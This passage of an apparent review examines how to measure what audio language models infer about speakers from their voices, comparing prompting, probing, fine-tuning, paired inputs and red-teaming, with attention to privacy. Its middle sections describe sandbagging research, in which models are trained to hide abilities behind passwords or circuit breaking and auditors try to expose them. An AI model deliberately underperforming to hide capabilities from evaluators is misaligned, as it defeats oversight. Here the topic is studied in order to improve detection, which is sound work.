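Speaker identity was almost perfectly readable at layer 6 but barely readable by layer 24, while gender stayed readable throughout. The paper gives a gender score of 0.998 for the last layer as well, but it reports that the score stayed within 5% of its peak only up to layer 33, so the true last-layer score may be somewhat lower.

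An evaluator who probed only the last layer would wrongly conclude that Gemma had never encoded who was speaking. The fading also doesn't show that the model couldn't use the speaker's identity in an answer. When a language model writes, each layer can use the previous layer's representation of the audio, so the seventh layer could use information from the sixth before it fades. Rahul and colleagues also gave the model only the recording, with no question, so the task didn't require it to keep track of the speaker. They didn't change the activations, and they say their results describe what is readable, not what the model uses. A better test for privacy would play two recordings, ask whether the speaker is the same, and probe the position where the model answers.

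### How much a low score can hide

A model can score low on direct questions about vocal information that it encodes well. These studies support fine-tuning more than better prompts as a way to get the model to use that information. Fine-tuning the language model worked in the VoxParadox study, for speakers' regions in AudioPrivacy, and for keeping secrets in VoxPrivacy. Retraining a small connecting component didn't work, and Bartelds and colleagues found that instructions to pay attention to tone had inconsistent effects.

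Few of these studies probe for health. The main exception is the pain study by Li and colleagues, in which models did no better than guessing when inferring pain from the voice. The team trained probes on Qwen2.5-Omni's activations for 41 speakers and tested them on ten others. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 74.1%, and a linear one reached 68.8%. A conventional classifier had reached 65.7% from acoustic measurements alone, so the model's activations added only a little. The best layer was the first block of the encoder, where the model has hardly processed the sound, and accuracy declined through the rest of the encoder and the language model. When speakers stated their pain in words, accuracy instead rose to almost 100% and stayed there.

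Better prompts did little to bring this information into the models' answers. Even with 20 labelled examples from the same speaker, the seven models' balanced accuracy was between 48% and 54%. Written measurements helped Gemini 3.1 Pro compare recordings, but they came from separate software, so this result doesn't show that the model could extract the evidence from the sound. The obvious next test would be to fine-tune a model on pain, which Li and colleagues didn't do.

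The same study has a clear example of information that a model encodes but can't report. A simple regression on the last layers of Qwen2.5-Omni explained about half the variation in pitch. Yet when given two versions of a recording with an exaggerated difference in pitch, the model chose the higher one only 60% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Three human listeners were right every time.

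All of the probing and patching results come from open models, most with 4 to 12 billion parameters, because outsiders can't read or change the activations of GPT-4o or Gemini. It is unclear whether larger commercial models lose vocal information in the same places. Outsiders can still change the recordings they give these models, for example by playing speech backwards. GPT-4o Audio scored higher on reversed clips, which shows that such a test can reveal abilities that don't appear when the model is asked directly about ordinary speech.

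## Elicitation, probing and red-teaming compared

The eight cases use five methods. Each method tests a different level and can wrongly suggest that a model has or lacks an ability.

| Method | Level it tests | Access it needs | How it misses an ability | How it reports a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Reportable | Ordinary use | The model refuses, follows the words, or answers in a form the grader can't match | The words give the answer away, or the model's favourite answer happens to be common |
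| Fine-tuning | Reportable after training | The weights or a fine-tuning service, plus labelled speakers | The labels are wrong or too few | Training teaches the ability, or the model learns a confounder |
| Paired inputs | Acted on | Ordinary use, plus control over the voice | The words settle the decision whatever the voice | The recordings differ in something else, or the responses vary by chance |
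| Probes | Encoded | Internal activations, plus labelled speakers | The probe reads the wrong layer, or the information is nonlinear | The raw input alone would have been enough |
| Red-teaming | Reportable or acted on | Ordinary use and people's time | Nobody thinks of trying it | Testers read meaning into ordinary mistakes |

When a model is asked directly, even the scoring method can determine whether it seems to have an ability. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether SALMONN, an open audio model, could answer two-choice questions about the speaker's identity, such as male or female, from the sound alone. It scored 60% when software read its written answers and excluded the roughly one-fifth that matched neither option. It scored 45%, below chance, when the team instead compared the probabilities it gave the two options. The form of the request matters too. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning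 How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that a language model could retrieve a fact when asked one way but not another.

### Examples, reasoning and fine-tuning

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show the best it can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For a translation task, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. In the pain study, the written measurements that helped Gemini 3.1 Pro compare recordings were more like the dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a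 model lacks a capability, because nobody can try every prompt.

Putting labelled examples in the prompt is the easiest form of elicitation. The examples don't change the model's weights, but they show it which categories to use, what form the answer should take and, if it can use them, how the categories differ. Worked examples and reasoning together raised Qwen2.5-Omni from chance to 83.3% on dementia. But twenty labelled recordings of the same speaker did not help any of the seven models asked about pain.

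Reasoning before answering lets a model build on intermediate steps, which helps if the evidence is easy to put into words, such as long pauses or a limited vocabulary, but may hurt if it is hard to describe. To reason about an accent, a model first has to describe it, and a description such as "clear, with a steady rhythm" leaves out most of what distinguishes a Scottish speaker from an American one. That may be why asking Qwen2-Audio for reasons made it worse at identifying accents.

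In fine-tuning, the model answers questions about labelled recordings, and software adjusts its weights slightly after each answer to make the correct one more likely. After many repetitions, the evaluator tests the model on people who weren't in the training recordings. Fine-tuning can overcome a refusal, an unhelpful habit such as relying on the words spoken, or an unfamiliar question format. But the evaluator needs to know how many labels fine-tuning requires and how to interpret a failure.

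### Models with abilities hidden on purpose

Nobody has a full list of what an ordinary model can do, so researchers test elicitation on models whose abilities they have deliberately hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues did this in 2024 with *password-locked models*. They trained each model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

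Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and mathematics problems, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full solution contains more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

Inferring a trait from a voice is like answering a multiple-choice question, so each label gives the model only a little information. If an evaluator fine-tunes an audio model on five labelled speakers and sees no improvement, that is very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

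The quality of the demonstrations also matters. When they came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models did better than that model but often stayed well below their own hidden level of performance, however many demonstrations they received. Wrong labels, such as a health label that misses most illness, could limit an audio model in the same way.

The team also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model generated answers, software identified the correct ones, and the team trained the model on those. This recovered most of the performance on code but worked much less well on mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

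*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by adding ordinary models. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test unless given a password. The other three didn't sandbag, but some had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to find the sandbaggers.

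The auditors spent 160 person-hours using transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified one of five models correctly. Prompting misled them most. They tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses and an instruction to do badly, and many of these raised the ordinary models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'. Trying many prompts can also inflate the best score by chance. If a model were guessing on 100 two-choice questions and the results of the prompts were independent, the best of 16 would score about 59% on average. An evaluator should therefore choose the prompt using one group of speakers and report its score on another.

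The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, Cedar, but they also responded to double negatives, a harmless habit that the first team had trained into other models. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

Once the auditors could fine-tune, training on one correct demonstration raised Cedar's score above the level it reached with its password. Training would also have raised the other sandbagger, Oak, by about 36 points on the only test where it was sandbagging, but the auditors ran out of time to train it on that kind of task. Ordinary models improved too, and a ten-point gain on science questions helped convince the auditors that one of them was sandbagging. They classified two of five models correctly. They had also kept the training checkpoint that scored best on the test, which would raise the apparent gain even for a model that wasn't sandbagging.

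Training a model on one task didn't reliably reveal its hidden abilities on another. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others, even those with different passwords. In the later study, this worked for Cedar, which sandbagged on many tests, but it didn't work against selective sandbagging. By analogy, fine-tuning an audio model to infer age might reveal little about what it can infer about health.

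Other researchers have looked for ways to recover hidden abilities without changing a model's weights. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), a 2025 comparison by Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover these abilities but steering a model's activations could not. The 2026 paper intervened on activations in selected parts of the network, which worked as well as fine-tuning for multiple-choice reasoning in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But the method recovered nothing from models trained with *circuit breaking*, which alters the internal representations as well as the answers when the password is missing.

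An intervention like this requires knowing how the model's activations differ between when it is trying and when it isn't. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who could use the password to find that difference would not need elicitation. Its method is therefore to write the beginning of the model's answer, which recovers part of the ability without training or examples. The same technique revealed the planted gender in more than 90% of attempts.

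All of these experiments used language models with abilities that researchers had deliberately instilled or preserved. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that such abilities may be more prominent than naturally hidden ones, and therefore easier to recover. Unlocking the ability took two to four times as much data in a small model that had learned to hide it from the start of training. An audio model's ability to detect an illness, if it has one, may be even less prominent.

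### When fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning raised Oak's score by 36 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from fine-tuning must have come from something other than undoing the sandbagging. Tic-tac-toe is an even clearer example. After training on one demonstration, most of the models won nearly every game by repeating the winning moves they had been taught, which worked because the opponent always played the same way.

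The number of labels puts a rough limit on how much the model could have learned from training. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so 20 of them can single out one rule from about a million (2²⁰). That is enough to choose between features the model already computes, such as high and low pitch, but probably too little to specify a new way of analysing sound. With 20,000 labels, the limit is too loose to rule out new learning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formalises the distinction between drawing out existing abilities and teaching new ones, with definitions that researchers can apply in experiments.

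Speed of learning is another clue to whether a model already had an ability. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned language models to match medical terms with their code numbers. The models finished learning after ten passes through the data for pairs where they already showed some trace of the right answer, but were still learning other pairs up to the twentieth pass. An ability that appears early in fine-tuning is therefore more likely to have been there already, though an easy skill would also appear early.

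Models can also gain an ability during training and then lose it. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained image models on class names alone. Their scores on one measure of understanding, tested on material held out of training, rose from about 14 to between 16 and 18 and then fell again, so testing only the final version would have missed the temporary gain.

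The best way to separate revealing from teaching is to give a *control model* the same training. The control should be able to learn as well as the audited model but lack the ability in question. Here is an invented example, in which both models train on 200 labelled speakers and take the test on 400 others:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 52% | 71% | 19 points |
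| Control model | 50% | 62% | 12 points |

The control gained 12 points by learning from the labels, so only the remaining seven points are evidence of an ability the audited model already had. Even those could be due to chance, since each score has a margin of error of about five points.

A perfect control exists only for planted abilities, because researchers can keep a copy of the model from before they planted the ability. For an ordinary audio model, an evaluator could use the same model with an untrained encoder, or a standard speech network, as the control. AudioPrivacy provides a rough version of the second comparison. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's gain on a speaker's region from zero to 41%, but the specialised networks reached 29% after training on the same speakers. Much of Qwen's ability after training may therefore have come from the training data.

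Another test can sometimes show whether fine-tuning gave a model a new ability or got it to use one it already had. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, fine-tuning on other audio questions raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on speakers' gender from 3% to 100%, even without access to extra encoder layers. The same model had scored 95% on gender in HearSay with no such training. It could already infer gender from a voice, and fine-tuning taught it to rely on the voice rather than the words.

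Someone with enough labelled recordings can build a profiling tool whether the training reveals an existing ability or teaches a new one. The distinction matters more for people who use the released model, because an ability that only an evaluator's training added can't affect how that model treats them.

### Profiling speakers and following the words

Wang, Lin and colleagues concluded from HearSay that audio models profile people by voice, while LISTEN and VoxParadox suggest that such models rely mostly on the words. Several models appear in more than one of these tests, so the disagreement doesn't come from testing different models. The table gives these models' percentage accuracy on gender and age.

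| Model | Gender, HearSay | Gender, VoxParadox | Age, HearSay | Age, VoxParadox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 95.3 | 3.0 | 23.2 | 2.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 95.1 | 24.5 | 36.7 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 93.9 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 15.0 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The stimuli explain much of the difference. A lecturer talking about chemistry rarely mentions their gender, so the voice is usually the only evidence of it. In VoxParadox, the speaker sounds male but claims to be female. The models can infer gender from the sound, but give the sound little weight when the words contradict it.

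The prompts also differed, since HearSay told models to ignore the spoken words and VoxParadox didn't. This probably matters less, because a warning in the prompt didn't stop Qwen2-Audio from following false descriptions of the speaker. Nobody seems to have tested the two explanations together, which an evaluator could do by playing both sets of recordings with both prompts and comparing the four combinations.

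LISTEN differs from HearSay mainly in its trait and its baseline. It tested emotion, with eight options in the condition with neutral words, so a score of 34% is much better than it looks beside 94% for gender. A fairer comparison is the share of the possible improvement over guessing that a model achieves:

share = (accuracy − guessing) / (100 − guessing)

The table applies this to Qwen2.5-Omni. It uses the HearSay traits on which the model did better than guessing and the neutrally worded recordings from Chen and colleagues' LISTEN.

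| Trait | Benchmark | Accuracy | Guessing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | HearSay | 93.9 | 50.0 | 88% |
| Emotion | LISTEN | 34.0 | 12.5 | 25% |
| Social stratum | HearSay | 46.8 | 33.3 | 20% |
| Accent | HearSay | 26.3 | 14.3 | 14% |
| Age | HearSay | 26.9 | 25.0 | 3% |

On this scale, LISTEN, which concludes that models mainly transcribe, found a stronger vocal ability than HearSay, which concludes that they profile speakers, found for any trait except gender. The comparison is rough because LISTEN used multiple-choice questions and clips averaging 3.5 seconds, with actors voicing all the clips that had neutral words, while HearSay had a second model grade free answers. Still, both sets of scores are consistent with this model inferring gender well from the voice and most other things poorly.

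The tests also suit different attributes. People seldom misstate their gender to a voice assistant, so HearSay's recordings are closer to ordinary use for gender, and a model's tendency to rely on words over voice when the two conflict protects hardly anyone. Words and mood do conflict in ordinary life, as when someone says "I'm fine" in a shaky voice, so the conflict tests are a better guide to how models infer emotion.

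### A search for abilities nobody has listed

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what else an audio model can infer, and draws up a list of 40 two-way traits, such as whether a speaker smokes, is left-handed or slept badly. For each trait, half the speakers have it and half don't, so guessing scores 50%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of noticing a true accuracy of 55%. For one trait, the number of speakers needed is

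n = ((z₁ × √(0.5 × 0.5) + z₂ × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.5))²

where z₁ is 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84, for the 80% chance of success. This gives about 780 speakers.

Testing 40 traits at the 5% level would produce two significant results on average even if the model could infer none of them. The *Bonferroni correction* guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.125%, z₁ rises to 3.23, and the search needs about 1,650 speakers. The number of speakers needed depends much more on how well the model can infer a trait than on how many traits are tested.

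| Traits screened | True accuracy | Speakers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 780 |
| 40 | 55% | 1,650 |
| 60 | 55% | 1,750 |
| 40 | 52% | 10,300 |
| 40 | 60% | 410 |
| 40 | 65% | 180 |

These have to be independent speakers. If a model's results on recordings of the same person have a correlation of 0.5, then ten recordings each from 78 people are worth only about 142 speakers:

780 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 142

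Rare traits are even harder to test, because an evaluator would have to recruit about 16,500 people to find 825 with a condition that affects 5% of the population. Existing benchmarks are much smaller. HearSay took its body-weight data from a collection of 345 speakers. With four weight categories, a single test on 345 people has an 80% chance of detecting a model's ability to infer weight only if its accuracy is at least about seven percentage points above guessing.

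If the search finds nothing, the evaluator needs some assurance that it could have found something, which *positive controls* provide. The evaluator trains copies of the model to recognise some harmless trait, such as whether the speaker has just climbed a flight of stairs, but not to mention it. Colleagues then run the whole search on these copies without knowing what was planted. Some planted abilities should be as weak as the ones the search is meant to find. A method that misses a quarter of such abilities would still find ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

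Because of a check of this kind, Banerjee and colleagues drew no conclusion from their failed attempt to copy later activations into earlier layers. On the task the technique was designed for, it improved 14 of 300 answers and made 12 worse.

A trait that passes the screen needs to be confirmed on new speakers. With 1,650 speakers and 40 traits, a score has to reach about 54% to count as significant. A trait with a true accuracy of 52% can therefore pass only by luck, with a score that is too high. The new speakers should come from a different source, because the same clinic's microphone could distort both tests.

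Even a perfect screen covers only the traits on its list. Red-teamers can add to the list by using the model freely and noting anything that seems to depend on the voice or the background, as OpenAI's testers did before the company wrote fixed tests for GPT-4o. Few people would have thought to list a speaker's region as something that footsteps and claps can reveal. Adding 20 proposed traits to the original 40 takes only about 100 more speakers, so testers have little reason to reject unlikely suggestions.

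Red-teamers' suggestions are only hypotheses. The sandbagging exercise included a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors were using Llama 3.1 8B as their example of an innocent model, yet they found much of the copy's behaviour suspicious. An automated agent also took another innocent model's score of 49.9% as a possible sign that it was aiming for 50%. Taylor and colleagues attribute the first mistake partly to the auditors' expectations. A red-teamer who believes that a model can detect illness may be just as easily persuaded by a few lucky guesses.

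### Collecting sensitive labels and publishing the tests

A search of this size would collect 66,000 answers, many of them private, from 1,650 people, alongside recordings that could identify them. The evaluator can collect fewer answers by asking the new speakers only about the traits that passed the screen. If five traits passed, each new speaker would answer five questions instead of 40. Paired-voice tests can use synthetic voices and need no private labels, though testing with a synthetic cough doesn't show whether a model can detect a real illness.

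Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that the biographical details they collected about lecturers for HearSay were already public. But a lecturer who agreed to have a talk filmed didn't necessarily agree to have her voice linked to her income, and neither the video nor the biography made that link. AudioPrivacy asked volunteers, which is easier to defend but more expensive. Priva-See's volunteers judged guesses about themselves, so the researchers didn't need a full list of everyone's private traits.

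Volunteers should also learn in advance whether they will be told what a model infers about them. If three out of four of a classifier's depression flags are wrong, telling people they were flagged could cause needless worry, but withholding the result could keep someone from learning that they may need help.

Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their test recordings to train a model for unauthorised profiling, and they require researchers to apply for access and use the data only for non-commercial academic work. They print their prompts in full, which seems much less risky because anyone could write similar ones. Labelled recordings are harder to replace, and AudioPrivacy's fine-tuning needed only 800 speakers.

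Methods that help models pick up more from speech raise the same problem. Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani warn that the abilities they strengthened could be used for surveillance or discriminatory decisions, and they call for consent and privacy protections. The same training might also help an emergency dispatcher recognise that a caller is crying.

Luo and colleagues found that research on attacking audio models is well ahead of research on defending them, which is a reason for caution about publishing more attacks. But secrecy also has drawbacks, as with OpenAI's unpublished questions about speaker identification. As a compromise, an independent body could keep the labelled recordings, run the tests itself and publish the scores. Developers could not then train on the test, and the recordings would not be released, but volunteers would have to trust that body with their voices.
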